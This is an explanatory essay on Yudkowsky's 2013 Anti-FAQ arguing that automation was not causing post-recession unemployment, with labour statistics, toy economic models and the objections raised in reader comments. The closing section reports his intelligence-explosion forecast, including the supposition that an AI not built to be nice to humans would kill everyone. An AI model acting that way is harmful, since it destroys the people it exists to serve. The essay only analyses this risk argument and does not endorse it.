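# Yudkowsky's 2013 argument that automation was not causing unemployment

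## What was Yudkowsky answering in 2013?

In July 2013 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ* that artificial intelligence was not causing the high unemployment left over from the Great Recession of 2007–2009. He attributed the recession to trouble in the financial system. He thought jobs had not returned afterwards because something new was keeping people who lost one job from finding another, and he listed many possible causes, chiefly monetary policy and labor-market rules.

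The Anti-FAQ is an imagined dialogue between Yudkowsky and a questioner who worries that automation is causing unemployment. He posted it on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and AI, at a time when that worry was easy to understand.

### The labor market after the recession

US unemployment rose from 5.0 percent in December 2007, when the recession began, to 9.5 percent in June 2009, when the recession officially ended. It peaked at 10.0 percent that October, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics in *The Recession of 2007–2009* (2012). Employment took even longer to recover. In November 2011, 47 months after the recession began, it was still more than 4 percent below its starting level. By the same point after the start of the November 1973 recession, employment had grown by more than 7 percent.

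Many of the people who lost jobs also stayed jobless for a long time. Official statistics count someone as long-term unemployed after 27 weeks of looking for work. Kosanovich and Sherman (2015) report in *Trends in Long-Term Unemployment* that this group peaked at 6.7 million people in the second quarter of 2010, or 45.1 percent of all the unemployed. The median successful job search took 5.1 weeks in 2007 and 10.3 weeks in 2010.

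The US job market had improved somewhat by the time Yudkowsky wrote. *The Employment Situation* (2013), the Bureau of Labor Statistics' newest monthly release, put unemployment in June 2013 at 7.6 percent, or 11.8 million people, of whom 4.3 million (36.7 percent) were long-term unemployed. A year earlier the rate had been 8.2 percent, with a million more people in long-term unemployment. The questioner in the Anti-FAQ asserts that "unemployment is rising", which was wrong for the United States, but Yudkowsky does not dispute it. The same release does contain better support for the questioner's premise. The share of adults with a job was 58.7 percent, against 58.6 percent a year before, so the unemployment rate was falling mostly because a smaller share of adults was in the labor force.

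Economists call this a "jobless recovery", meaning that output starts growing again after a recession but employment does not. It had happened before 2009. The Bureau of Labor Statistics noted in *Long-term unemployment in recent recessions* (2006) that US employment rose by 1.5 percent within a year after the recessions of the mid-1970s and early 1980s, but hardly moved in the year after each of the 1990–91 and 2001 recessions. Yudkowsky's statement that jobs "came back strongly" after previous recessions therefore fits the older recessions but not those of 1990–91 and 2001.

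A more ordinary explanation for the weak job growth was that the economy was growing slowly. In *This Time May Not Be That Different* (2011), Murat Tasci of the Cleveland Fed compared recoveries since the late 1940s and found that employment growth after 2009 was about what one would expect given the slow growth in output. GDP grew about 2.8 percent a year in the first two years of the last three recoveries, against an average of 4.7 percent for all the recoveries he compared. Tasci cautioned that output and employment move together without one simply causing the other. But if he was right, little of the weak job growth was left to attribute to robots or to any fundamental change in the labor market.

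### The case for blaming technology

The best-known statement of the rival view was *Race Against The Machine*, by the MIT researchers Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee (2012). It started from an oddity in the recovery. Companies were growing and earning profits again, and by 2010 investment in equipment and software was back at 95 percent of its historical peak. Layoffs had returned to normal, but firms were barely hiring.

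Brynjolfsson and McAfee sorted the existing explanations into three. The cyclical account held that the economy was growing too slowly to put people back to work. The stagnation account held that innovation had slowed down. The "end of work" account, named after a 1995 book by Jeremy Rifkin, held that machines were displacing people for good. They accepted part of each. They agreed that demand was weak but said this was "not the whole story". They agreed that median income had stalled, but thought this was because technology had sped up and left many people behind. They also agreed that computers were taking over tasks that experts had recently considered safe, such as driving and translation, while some human skills were becoming more valuable. They called the result a "Great Restructuring". They proposed new kinds of business and better education so that people could work with the machines,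 and described themselves as hugely optimistic about the digital future.

Stated that way, Brynjolfsson and McAfee's position is closer to Yudkowsky's than the titles suggest. All three agreed that workers displaced in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries had found other work, and that this adjustment was now going badly. Brynjolfsson and McAfee said that what had changed was the speed and reach of technology. Yudkowsky thought automation had been advancing fairly steadily all along, so something else must have changed.

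The press version was starker. A month before the Anti-FAQ, MIT Technology Review's *How Technology Is Destroying Jobs* (2013) described a chart that Brynjolfsson liked to show. It shows US productivity and employment rising together for decades after the Second World War, but from 2000 productivity keeps rising while employment sags. He and McAfee called this the "great decoupling", and Brynjolfsson was confident that technology was driving both trends. The labor economists interviewed for the article did not share his confidence. David Autor of MIT doubted that productivity had grown so robustly, and saw little evidence linking the slowdown in jobs to computers. Richard Freeman of Harvard said "No one really knows", since shifts in trade and two financial crises fell in the same years. That seems right, because the chart shows when the change happened but not what caused it. These economists'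 doubts also suggest that Yudkowsky's skepticism was fairly ordinary among people who studied the question professionally.

The view that automation was not causing unemployment was less common in the newspapers. A 2013 Associated Press investigation, later quoted in The New York Review of Books, described middle-class jobs as "being obliterated by technology". A Brookings op-ed, *For the Last Time, Robots Do NOT Cause Unemployment*, complained that hardly a week went by without another such piece, and singled out a May 2013 essay by the blogger Kevin Drum. In *The rise of the robots*, the economist Robert Skidelsky (2013) denied that automation had caused the rise in unemployment since 2008, but thought that "sooner or later, we will run out of jobs". Yudkowsky also treated current and future unemployment as separate questions, but his forecast was very different.

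Yudkowsky named neither Brynjolfsson nor McAfee in the post. The essayist Gwern Branwen objected to this in the comments, saying that Yudkowsky had not engaged with the serious proponents. Yudkowsky replied that he had been reading McAfee and the economist Tyler Cowen, and that Gwern's comment was the most impressive case for the other side he had seen.

### Why he wrote it

Yudkowsky had founded LessWrong and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. He was not an economist, and he admitted in the Anti-FAQ that he knew less about macroeconomics than about AI. He argued that automation was not causing unemployment, although someone in his position might have been expected to welcome alarm about robots.

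When a reader asked Yudkowsky why he wrote about the topic, he gave two reasons. He wanted to dispel, at least partly, a view of MIRI as a place where people "pontificate" about AI risk and look gravely concerned. He also hoped to attract young economists to work on the intelligence explosion, a hypothesized rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI improving itself. These motives explain why the post, oddly, is mostly about labor economics and then turns to superintelligence near the end, but they don't bear on whether its argument is right.

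### Hot dogs and buns

The economic argument starts from a toy economy much like the one in Paul Krugman's magazine essay *The Accidental Theorist* (1997). Krugman's economy makes only hot dogs and buns, people insist on having them together, and labor is the only input.

In Yudkowsky's version, a hot dog takes 2 units of labor and a bun takes 1. With 30 units of labor, the economy makes 10 pairs, using 20 units on hot dogs and 10 on buns. Then someone invents a machine that cuts the labor in a hot dog to 1 unit. A pair now takes 2 units, so the same 30 units of labor make 15 pairs, with 15 units going to hot dogs and 15 to buns. A quarter of the hot-dog workforce has moved to making buns, everyone still has a job, and the economy produces 50% more food.

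Yudkowsky rejected the outcome that first comes to mind, in which people keep eating exactly 10 pairs. Those pairs now take 20 units of labor, so the other 10 units stand idle.

| | Labor on hot dogs | Labor on buns | Idle labor | Pairs made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machine | 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| After, with re-employment | 15 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| After, with output stuck at 10 pairs | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

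Economists call the reasoning behind the last row the "lump of labour fallacy", the mistaken assumption that there is a fixed amount of work to do, so that each automated job leaves one more person jobless. Yudkowsky compared the two outcomes in *A quick econ FAQ for AI/ML folks concerned about technological unemployment*, a 2017 primer for AI researchers published on the explanatory website Arbital, and added that the good outcome might not arrive right away.

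It also depends on several assumptions. People must want the 5 extra pairs and be able to pay for them. The hot-dog makers must be able to learn baking, and the bakeries must be free to hire them at a wage that sales of the extra buns will cover. Baking must also remain a job for people, because if a machine could make buns for less than a person needs to live on, the displaced workers would have no jobs to move to. In 2013, Yudkowsky thought it was beyond serious doubt that people wanted more goods and services. Much of the world was poor, and many professionals would have hired a cook or a maid if they could have afforded one.

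Whether people can pay is a separate question, and adding money to the example shows why he looked to the financial system. Suppose each unit of labor earns $1 and prices just cover wages. Before the machine, a pair costs $3 and people spend $30 on 10 pairs. The machine lowers the price to $2, so the same $30 buys 15 pairs. If there is no machine, but total spending falls to $20 while wages stay at $1, employers can pay for only 20 units of labor. Ten units are then idle, as many as in the bottom row of the table, without any change in technology.

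That total is called "aggregate demand", meaning all the spending on goods and services in an economy. Because the term is easy to confuse with how much people want things, Yudkowsky explained it in the Arbital primer as total purchasing power. Nominal gross domestic product (NGDP) measures much the same quantity from the output side, as the money value of what an economy produces, without adjusting for inflation. In the example, NGDP is $30 both before and after the machine arrives, even though real output has gone up by half.

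Yudkowsky pointed to farming as evidence that real economies behave like the second row of the table. He wrote in the Anti-FAQ that the share of people who farmed fell from 95 percent to 2 percent over about four centuries in developed countries that still feed themselves. If the lump-of-labour reasoning were sound, 93 percent of people would now be out of work. His numbers are rough (in the 2017 primer they became 98 percent and 3 percent), but the direction is not in dispute. MIT Technology Review reported that 41 percent of Americans worked in agriculture in 1900 and 2 percent in 2000.

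This is good evidence about the long run but much weaker about any particular decade, because ten bad years hardly show up in a comparison across four hundred. Lawrence Katz, a Harvard economist who has studied these transitions, told the magazine that "we never have run out of jobs" and that workers can take decades to acquire the expertise new kinds of work require.

### Comparative advantage

A natural objection is that some people may be worse than machines, or worse than other people, at everything. Yudkowsky answered in the comments with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. The Arbital primer gives the example of Alice, who can grow 20 apples or 10 oranges with one unit of labor, and Bob, who can grow 50 apples or 100 oranges with the same labor and so is better at both.

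To grow one more apple, Alice gives up half an orange and Bob gives up two oranges, so both gain if she sells him apples at any price in between. Suppose they swap one for one, and Alice has 10 units of labor and wants equal numbers of each fruit. Alone, she can grow about 67 apples and 67 oranges. If she grows only apples, she has 200 and can trade 100 of them for 100 of Bob's oranges. Bob spends 1 unit of labor growing those oranges, whereas growing 100 apples himself would have taken him 2.

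But the principle only guarantees that Alice does better than she would alone. If she were a hundred times less productive at both fruits, the ratios would not change and trade would still help her, but it would only raise her from two-thirds of an apple and two-thirds of an orange to one of each, and she would starve. One commenter on the Anti-FAQ applied this to wages, saying that if the work a person is relatively best at is worth 50 cents an hour, that is still a starvation wage. Someone replied that many people on Earth would be glad to earn 50 cents an hour, and was told that nobody could live on it in the San Francisco Bay Area.

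Gwern raised a different objection, that comparative advantage "isn't magic pixie dust" and does not guarantee that there is anything worth hiring a given person to do. An employer has to train, supervise and trust a worker, and the apples-and-oranges example leaves out the costs of doing so. For someone whose labor brings in very little, those costs can easily exceed the gain from trade. Yudkowsky did not think this explained unemployment in 2013, since people who needed a few weeks of training had found jobs in 1920. By 2017 he was warning that people could also do badly even if the theory held, because housing, health care or college might stay too expensive for the wages they could still earn.

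## Why did he blame failed re-employment instead of machines?

Yudkowsky's main argument in *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ* is that automation can't, on its own, explain why unemployment became high, because it was already replacing workers when unemployment was low. Machines had been taking over jobs since the Industrial Revolution, and the people who lost those jobs had found others. Mechanical looms replaced hand-weavers, the Model T wiped out the horse-and-buggy trade, and skilled jobs kept disappearing in the 1920s, 1980s and 1990s.

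The recession also didn't fit the robot theory, because it began in the financial system and Yudkowsky knew of no leap in automation in 2008. The people who lost their jobs that year had been doing useful work the year before, with much the same machines. Once spending recovered, employers should have wanted them back, at least for their old jobs. He concluded that the "engine of reemployment" had broken.

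This only works if automation had been fairly steady and if spending really had recovered. Readers challenged both.

Productivity figures supported Yudkowsky's claim that the pace of automation was steady. If machines were replacing people unusually fast, output per worker should have been growing unusually fast, but economists in 2013 were asking why productivity growth had slowed. The AI researcher Paul Christiano later made the same point in a comment on a page by Andreev (2015), *Will Narrow AI Seriously Affect Long-Term Employment?*, which restates much of the Anti-FAQ. He could not reconcile the productivity data with the automation explanation unless something else was lowering productivity.

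Andreev himself added a reason for doubt, that new technology now spreads faster. Cars took about 25 years to reach 60 percent of US households, and the internet took about 15. Gwern also pointed out that computers improved smoothly for decades but showed almost no effect on productivity until the 1990s, so steady technical progress can have very uneven results. That is a fair point about technology in general, but it helps the robot theory less, because a firm that has already replaced its staff with machines produces the same output with fewer people, which raises measured productivity.

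Yudkowsky also thought AI was an odd kind of automation to single out, because ordinary software and the internet had affected far more jobs, for example when people ordered books online or used a spreadsheet in place of an accountant. Factories had robotic arms before those arms had machine vision. He thought shifts in global trade had mattered more than automation in the preceding decade. In his view, automation has a weak effect in any one year but continues in the same direction, whereas trade shifts and financial crises have larger effects that may reverse within a decade.

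Gwern replied that much of this ordinary software was AI, or at least had come out of AI labs, and that people stop calling something AI once it works. This is mostly a dispute about the word "AI". If all software counts as AI, then AI had been spreading through offices for decades before 2008, and the timing problem remains.

Yudkowsky accepted that automation could add to unemployment while re-employment was failing, as could trade with China or a new class of college graduates. All of these free up people to do other work, which normally makes a country richer, and he thought they would leave people jobless only if something was stopping employers from hiring them.

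### What might have broken

One commenter objected that slow changes in regulation or education can't explain an abrupt shock, especially one that hit several countries at once. The reply in the thread described two stages. First, a collapse among lenders outside the regular banking system, along with overly tight money, cut total spending and caused the recession. Then slower changes, which had already made the recovery from the 2001 recession jobless, kept people from finding work again as spending rose.

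For the second stage, Yudkowsky looked for things that had changed since about 1950. He mainly suspected monetary policy and labor-market rules, but he also proposed other possible causes.

Several of his candidate explanations involve things that make hiring riskier or entering a trade harder. An employer who hires someone may face a lawsuit or be unable to fire a bad hire, and people dislike that sort of risk. Cities limit the number of taxis, states license hairdressers, and a doctor needs about 11 years of medical school and residency even to perform simple, repetitive surgery. Yudkowsky thought such a barrier would do little harm in one industry but could do a lot if most industries had one.

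Other obstacles to re-employment reduce what a worker gains from a job. A person's effective marginal tax rate is the share of each extra dollar earned that they lose to taxes and shrinking benefits. Yudkowsky had seen figures of 70 percent and higher for low-income families, though he did not vouch for them. At 70 percent, someone who earns an extra $1,000 keeps $300.

Training might also have got worse. People change employers more often now, so companies have less reason to teach them a trade. Companies may rely on colleges to teach it instead, but Yudkowsky doubted that colleges could, and retraining had become expensive. He also suspected that people in banking and financial markets were too busy trading with each other to lend to growing businesses on decent terms.

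Yudkowsky mentioned another theory, associated with the investor Peter Thiel, that technological progress had slowed. He thought this explained weak productivity growth better than it explained unemployment, since rehiring people for work they did in 2007 doesn't require new inventions. He also warned that his proposed explanations could not all be important, because there was only so much unemployment to explain.

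Gwern objected that Yudkowsky's list broke his own rule. If automation is too gradual to explain a sudden change, so is regulation that has built up over decades, such as New York's taxi medallions, which date from 1937. The two-stage account partly answers this, because a slow trend could hinder the recovery without causing the initial job losses, but automation could be such a trend too. A commenter asked whether Yudkowsky left it out because he thought automation was no different from a few decades earlier. That does seem to have been his reason, and it means that timing alone isn't enough to choose between machines and regulation as the explanation. He also needed to show that licensing, taxes and hiring risk had changed more since 1950 than automation had, and the post offers little data on that.

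### Had spending recovered?

Yudkowsky favored NGDP level targeting, in which a central bank promises to keep nominal GDP on a preset path and to make up any shortfall later. He took the idea from the market monetarists, economists who think central banks should stabilize total spending. A central bank controls the supply of money, so it can steer one quantity measured in money, such as nominal GDP, but it can't directly decide how many people have jobs.

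Suppose NGDP starts at 100 and the target path rises 5 percent a year. If NGDP grows only 4 percent in the first year, it reaches 104. The target for the second year is still 110.25, so the central bank now aims for growth of about 6 percent. If it aimed for 5 percent every year instead, NGDP would reach only 109.2 and never return to the original path. Because the bank promises to catch up, businesses can count on how much money their customers will have in total.

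Yudkowsky pointed out that inflation had been below the Federal Reserve's 2 percent target, even though some people had feared that the Fed's near-zero interest rates and bond purchases would cause hyperinflation. To market monetarists, falling NGDP meant that money was too tight, however low interest rates were.

This is hard to reconcile with his claim that jobs had not returned "even though NGDP has risen back to its previous level", at least in the United States. A commenter replied that NGDP had never had any catch-up growth and was still far below its earlier trend. The commenter added that Okun's law, a rule of thumb linking changes in unemployment to output growth, had held up well since the recession. If so, weak output growth would largely explain the missing jobs.

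Both statements about NGDP can be true. Suppose NGDP starts at 100 on a 5 percent growth path, falls to 97 in the first year, and then grows 4 percent a year.

| Year | NGDP on the path | Actual NGDP | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| 1 | 105 | 97 | 8% |
| 2 | 110 | 101 | 8% |
| 3 | 116 | 105 | 9% |
| 4 | 122 | 109 | 10% |
| 5 | 128 | 113 | 11% |

Spending passes its old level in the second year but keeps falling further behind the path. Suppose there are 100 workers at the start, the workforce grows 1 percent a year, and wages rise 4 percent a year whatever happens to spending. By year five, NGDP is 13 percent higher than at the start, but wages are 22 percent higher. If the same share of spending goes to wages as before, it pays for only about 93 workers out of a workforce of 105. Unemployment is severe, even though robots and new regulations played no part.

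Real wage growth would slow somewhat in a slump, so this overstates the effect. But the direction of the effect is right, and it fits Tasci's finding about slow output growth after 2009. Weak demand alone could probably explain more of the unemployment than Yudkowsky allowed, which leaves less for failed re-employment to explain.

Blaming failed re-employment does not hurt Yudkowsky's case for NGDP level targeting, and arguably strengthens it. He thought the policy might work even if demand was not the original problem. If labor rules had caused unemployment in the European Union, for instance, faster growth in spending might still fix most of it.

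### Australia and Germany

Yudkowsky cited one country as evidence for each of the two causes he suspected most. Australia had kept NGDP growing much more steadily than the United States or the European Union, and he wrote that it had seen no drop in employment. In Germany, unemployment fell from 11 percent to 5 percent between 2006 and 2012, after a series of labor-market reforms. Germany also had twice as many robots per person as the United States. He said this was probably not significant for the German economy as a whole, but would be strange if robots were the leading cause of unemployment.

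Readers had other explanations for Australia's success and Germany's improvement. Gwern guessed that Australia had done well by selling raw materials to China and restricting its supply of labor. Another commenter noted that Australia had a much higher minimum wage than the United States, and that employers there could not dismiss people at will. If hiring risk were a major cause of unemployment, Australia should have had more unemployment. A third had heard that Germany's improvement was mainly statistical, because people in temporary jobs that paid one euro an hour on top of their benefits counted as employed.

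The comparison with Germany is more useful as evidence against the theory that robots cause unemployment than as evidence for a particular policy. It suggests that a country can have plenty of robots and low unemployment at the same time. Someone who blamed robots would have to name what was protecting Germany, and would then be close to accepting Yudkowsky's view that institutions determine whether displaced workers find jobs. The comparison can't show which policy works because the two countries differ in so many other ways, and Yudkowsky admitted that other things had been going on in Germany.

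### Workers nobody would hire

Another item on the list was Tyler Cowen's idea of "zero marginal product" workers. Hiring them would add nothing to an employer's output, so no wage would be low enough to make them worth hiring. Cowen's evidence was that output had recovered while employment had not. The Money Illusion's *How plausible is the zero marginal product of workers hypothesis?* quotes him asking what a boss should conclude after firing ten people and seeing no drop in output.

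Output can recover without certain workers because customers aren't buying more, so the recovery is weak evidence of what those workers could produce. When the hot-dog economy gets stuck at 10 pairs, for example, the idle third of its labor could still make five more.

Woolsey (2011) proposed a thought experiment to separate the two explanations. Suppose customers start spending 5 percent more. If the unemployed have nothing to contribute, firms that hire them will produce no more than before, so prices and the pay of people who already have jobs will both rise by about 5 percent. If the unemployed are productive, output will rise. Woolsey did not believe the first outcome would happen, but nobody could run the test in 2013 because spending had not caught up in that way.

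A writer on the economics site Econlib (2011) partly defended the idea, finding it implausible that so many workers had become worthless in three years but more plausible that the internet had made them so over fifteen. The writer also loosened the definition to cover people who produce too little to be worth the cost of hiring and supervising. As support, the writer cited research by Garett Jones and Daniel Rothschild showing that many of the people hired with federal stimulus money had already been employed. That could mean that the unemployed had little to offer, or just that employers prefer applicants with recent experience. A critic of Cowen on Econlib thought the real dispute was whether these workers' low productivity was a lasting feature of a skill-based economy or a temporary result of weak demand.

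In his version of the idea, Yudkowsky blamed employers' poor information more than machines. If eight of ten long-term unemployed people would each add $10 an hour to a business, and the other two would each cost it $50 an hour through mistakes or theft, hiring all ten would lose the business $20 an hour. An employer who can't tell them apart will hire none of them. Yudkowsky suggested that telling them apart might be harder than in 1950 because fear of lawsuits had made references less reliable, and because more of the productive workers now had college degrees, which lowered the average productivity of people without one.

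Gwern thought some people were not worth hiring even for free, and that the obvious reason was that production had become more skilled and more fragile. A loose bolt had cost NASA $135 million, he wrote, and a video of one employee spitting in food could cost a restaurant chain more than that employee would ever earn for it. When Yudkowsky asked how such people could find work in a local boom, Gwern answered that a boom changes who is worth hiring. In a real estate bubble, for example, it can be profitable to hire even a thoroughly dishonest person to stand on a sidewalk in a costume. This answer makes his position more realistic but concedes a good deal to Yudkowsky, because it implies that more spending would put at least some of these people to work.

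### Had automation changed?

Gwern argued more broadly that automation had changed in kind. Earlier machines replaced brute force, so workers could still sell their intelligence. Now machines were slowly replacing human intelligence too, and he thought that in some sectors they had already gone from complementing workers, which raises the value of their labor, to substituting for them.

Yudkowsky replied that automating one task usually makes other tasks more valuable, just as cheaper hot dogs make buns more valuable. Hand-weavers probably wouldn't have called their work unskilled either. And in 2013 people still cooked, did laundry and drove for a living. He said he would happily pay someone $5 an hour to drive him around, but not the price of a taxi, which looked to him like a problem of regulation and taxes. His reply is convincing for 2013, when machines could do little of this work,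 but it would no longer be convincing if they could do most of it.

Gwern also suggested how jobs could disappear in bursts even if automation advanced smoothly. Yudkowsky had argued that employers put off hiring because it is unpleasant and risky, and Gwern asked why the same wouldn't apply to firing. A company might keep staff it no longer needs for years, then let them all go in a recession, when it has an excuse and needs the money. Another commenter gave a similar account, in which the housing bubble had hidden a long decline in the need for workers and the recession then sped it up.

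This is a good answer to the claim that a gradual cause can't have sudden effects. Yudkowsky replied that it still didn't explain why people who lost their jobs could not find new ones, though displaced workers had done so for four centuries. He also asked Gwern how much he believed the theory. Gwern was undecided, and did not know how much of American unemployment it explained.

One commenter in the thread argued that new technology was now eliminating jobs faster than the economy could create them. Someone asked whether that meant more people should be leaving or losing their jobs than in the past, and the commenter predicted that they would be. The commenter then checked Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, which went back only to December 2000, and found that the separation rate, the share of employed people who leave or lose their jobs in a period, had fallen from 4.0 to 3.2 percent.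 The commenter declared the hypothesis false, but became less sure after finding that the number of temporary workers had grown by half in four years.

The figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Separations include people who quit, and fewer people quit when other jobs are scarce, so a bad labor market lowers the rate by itself. A reply in the thread also pointed out that the relevant number was how many jobs disappeared without being refilled. Still, a wave of automation big enough to cause mass unemployment should have produced many layoffs. The data fit better with employers who were slow to hire.

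### Fifty years of low wages

Cowen answered the Anti-FAQ on his blog in August 2013, disputing the assumption that the Industrial Revolution had gone well for workers. Kevin Drum quotes him at length in *The Robot Revolution Will Not Be a Rerun of the Industrial Revolution*, a Mother Jones response to the exchange. Cowen dated the new machines to the 1770s or 1780s and the big wage gains for British workers to the 1840s, which means more than fifty years of labor market trouble.

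He kept to this view. On the blog Marginal Revolution (2017), Cowen cited estimates by the economic historian Gregory Clark that English real wages may have fallen by about 10 percent between 1770 and 1810, and that sustained gains took 60 to 70 years to arrive. Cowen blamed war as well as the costs of adjustment.

The history of weaving is an especially big problem for Yudkowsky's argument, because he used it as an example of automation that had turned out fine. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, report that real wages for cotton weavers did not rise for decades, although cotton became one of Britain's largest industries. According to the MIT Stone Center's (2026) summary of their work, weavers gained at first, when machines made spun cotton cheaper, but their pay and conditions got worse once factories had machines that could weave. The economist David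 Ricardo had expected machinery to help workers, but he changed his mind after seeing what happened to the weavers.

Whether this was true of British workers in general is disputed. ITIF's *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025), from a technology-policy think tank, says that many prominent economic historians reject the fifty-year delay. It cites one study that found larger material gains after 1820 than even optimists had claimed, and another that found little change in labor's share of income between 1820 and 1870. But both findings concern the years after 1820, and if wages took off then, workers had still waited about forty years since the 1780s.

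Yudkowsky added Cowen's reply to his post on August 30. He remarked that, taken at face value, the reply suggested everything would be all right after fifty years. He also quoted a reader who argued that steam power had not spread to most British industries until the 1830s and 1840s. If so, the early machines were too few to have held down wages across the country, and the gains came soon after automation became widespread.

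Cowen's evidence also doesn't directly answer the question, since the figures are about wages and Yudkowsky was writing about unemployment, and a weaver whose pay falls still has a job. Cowen's second point helps connect the two. Modern governments pay benefits, and their regulations raise the fixed cost of hiring, so he expected that problems that once lowered wages would now lead people to leave the labor force. That fits the shrinking US labor force participation of 2013. Yudkowsky correctly replied that benefits and regulation were already on his list. Both thought that modern rules made it harder to adjust to automation, although Cowen gave automation a bigger role in creating the problem.

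Drum thought the Industrial Revolution was the wrong comparison. Its machines had done manual work, and the coming ones would do cognitive work too. Machines that could do anything a person can would still make the economy grow, but the growth would only create more jobs for robots. He also expected this revolution to go faster. By the time workers could hope for wage gains like those of the 1840s, almost no work would need a human. In Mother Jones' *Yes, the Luddites Were Wrong. But So Was Thomas Malthus* (October 2013), he called it a pet peeve when people argued that workers would be fine this time because they had been fine before.

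Yudkowsky accepted that human jobs might be gone in fifty years, but said this was a prediction about something new and could not be an effect people were already seeing. Drum had not really claimed otherwise. He wrote that "we aren't there yet" about an economy without human labor, and his argument assumed that the robot revolution would come.

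## What did he expect future AI to do to jobs?

Yudkowsky expected AI to matter far more in the future than it did in 2013, but he didn't accept forecasts as evidence about unemployment at the time. In *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ*, the questioner asks whether machines might already be replacing people permanently, and Yudkowsky answers "a dozen times no", because the future can't cause the past. A commenter objected that expectations can affect the present, since people who thought AI would take over in five years wouldn't build factories or train workers. Expectations can have this effect in principle, but they would be an odd explanation for the layoffs of 2008.

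### The next fifteen years

The main change he considered for the ten years after 2013 was driverless cars, which he thought might or might not arrive. If they did, he expected them to take another small "bite" out of human labor, because most people don't drive for a living. Gwern replied that trucking alone employed about 3 percent of Americans, and doubted that many truckers could easily move to other jobs in logistics. Another commenter added that driverless cars would also affect parking attendants, insurance adjusters and other people whose work depends on human drivers.

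These replies imply a larger effect, but Yudkowsky's point mostly holds. If driverless trucks eliminated 3 percent of jobs over ten years, about 0.3 percent of workers would need new jobs each year, which a healthy labor market can manage. If none of the displaced workers found new jobs, unemployment would be about 3 percentage points higher by the end of the decade.

Yudkowsky wrote that if re-employment stayed broken and graduates kept struggling to find jobs, AI might one day be a significant part of what was putting people out of work. This was not his main forecast, and he did not expect it within 15 years, or before July 2028. Even then, he would not call AI the problem until central banks had adopted NGDP level targeting. That condition makes the forecast hard to test, because he could blame monetary policy for the same unemployment that someone else blamed on AI.

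### From complement to substitute

For the longer term, he deferred to *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a paper by the economist Robin Hanson. In Hanson's model, machines both complement workers and substitute for them. The complementary effect dominates at first, so wages rise as computers improve. Eventually substitution can dominate, and wages then fall as fast as computer prices do.

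Suppose a translator does 10 pages a day at $20 a page, earning $200. Software that looks up words lets her do 20 pages a day, so she earns $300 even if competition lowers the price to $15 a page. Then someone builds a machine that translates whole pages as well as she does. Nobody uses it when it costs $30 a page, but once it costs less than $15, customers won't pay her more than the machine's price.

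| Machine's price per page | Most that customers will pay her per page | Her earnings for 20 pages |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | $15 | $300 |
| $10 | $10 | $200 |
| $5 | $5 | $100 |
| $2.50 | $2.50 | $50 |

If food and rent cost her $60 a day, she can't live on what translation pays in the last row. She could look for other work, as the hot-dog makers did, but if machines can do the other jobs too, every wage falls the same way. Horses went through this after the car arrived, when their work became worth less than their upkeep.

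In this model, wages fall well before anyone becomes unemployable, so the unemployment rate could be a poor early warning. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* (2026) makes a related argument that people can stay employed while their wages face downward pressure and the gains go to the owners of capital.

Meanwhile, the economy as a whole would boom. Yudkowsky summarized Hanson's paper in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the technical report behind his own forecast. Hanson imagined computers running emulations of scanned human brains, so buying more computers would in effect mean buying more skilled labor. The world economy would then double within months.

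Hanson's scenario requires AI to move broadly and steadily past the equivalent of IQ 70, 80 and 90, until a growing share of people can do nothing that a machine doesn't do more cheaply. Yudkowsky thought this might be the first obvious extrapolation from standard economics and steady progress in AI, but "hardly a sure bet". He also wasn't convinced that people would keep their jobs by connecting their brains to computers, an idea the questioner takes from the futurist Ray Kurzweil. A person with an implant might still cost more than a machine working alone. He pointed out that engineers could now design a robotic rig to make a horse stronger, but this became possible only about a century after the Model T, and a car is much cheaper.

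### An intelligence explosion first

When the questioner demanded an opinion that events could prove wrong, Yudkowsky gave "a moderately strong 'No'" to whether AI would eventually cause mass unemployment. He expected an intelligence explosion to interrupt Hanson's scenario.

The idea comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such tasks could design even better machines. Whether this process keeps accelerating depends on how much each improvement helps with the next one. Yudkowsky compared it to a nuclear reactor, where physicists write *k* for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if *k* is above 1.

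The speed of the feedback matters too. In the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because it depended on the small share of neutrons that atoms release late. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same *k*, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Yudkowsky described three ways AI could go, with very different consequences for jobs. In an "intelligence fizzle", returns are too low to sustain growth. For example, if an AI gains only log *w* from an amount of work *w*, then 1,000 units of work gain it 3 units, using base-10 logarithms. Reinvesting those raises the gain to 3.001, and further rounds add almost nothing. People would then keep most skilled jobs, because smarter AIs would cost more than they were worth.

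With *k* slightly above 1, AI does a growing share of the world's work and economic growth gradually speeds up. Yudkowsky called this "intelligence combustion" and attributed roughly this view to Hanson, though Hanson had not confirmed it. The disruption would be unprecedented, but slow enough to give people some chance to react. Mass unemployment is most plausible in this scenario, because AI has time to spread through the economy.

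Yudkowsky favored the "explosion", in which an AI quickly becomes far more intelligent by rewriting its own software or getting more computers, without waiting for anyone to build new chip factories. He based this partly on evolution. *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from *Australopithecus*, so gains in intelligence apparently hadn't required exponentially more effort. He also argued that people had never been able to use their inventions to enlarge or speed up their own brains, as an AI could. He admitted that this version of the evolutionary argument was "incredibly oversimplified", and it is weak evidence of how hard AI software is to improve.

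Yudkowsky thought that after an intelligence explosion, people would flourish if the designers had built an AI that was nice to humans. If they hadn't, the AI would kill everyone and use the atoms in their bodies for something else, "after which human unemployment would be zero". He expected neither outcome to leave poor people unable to find work as janitors.

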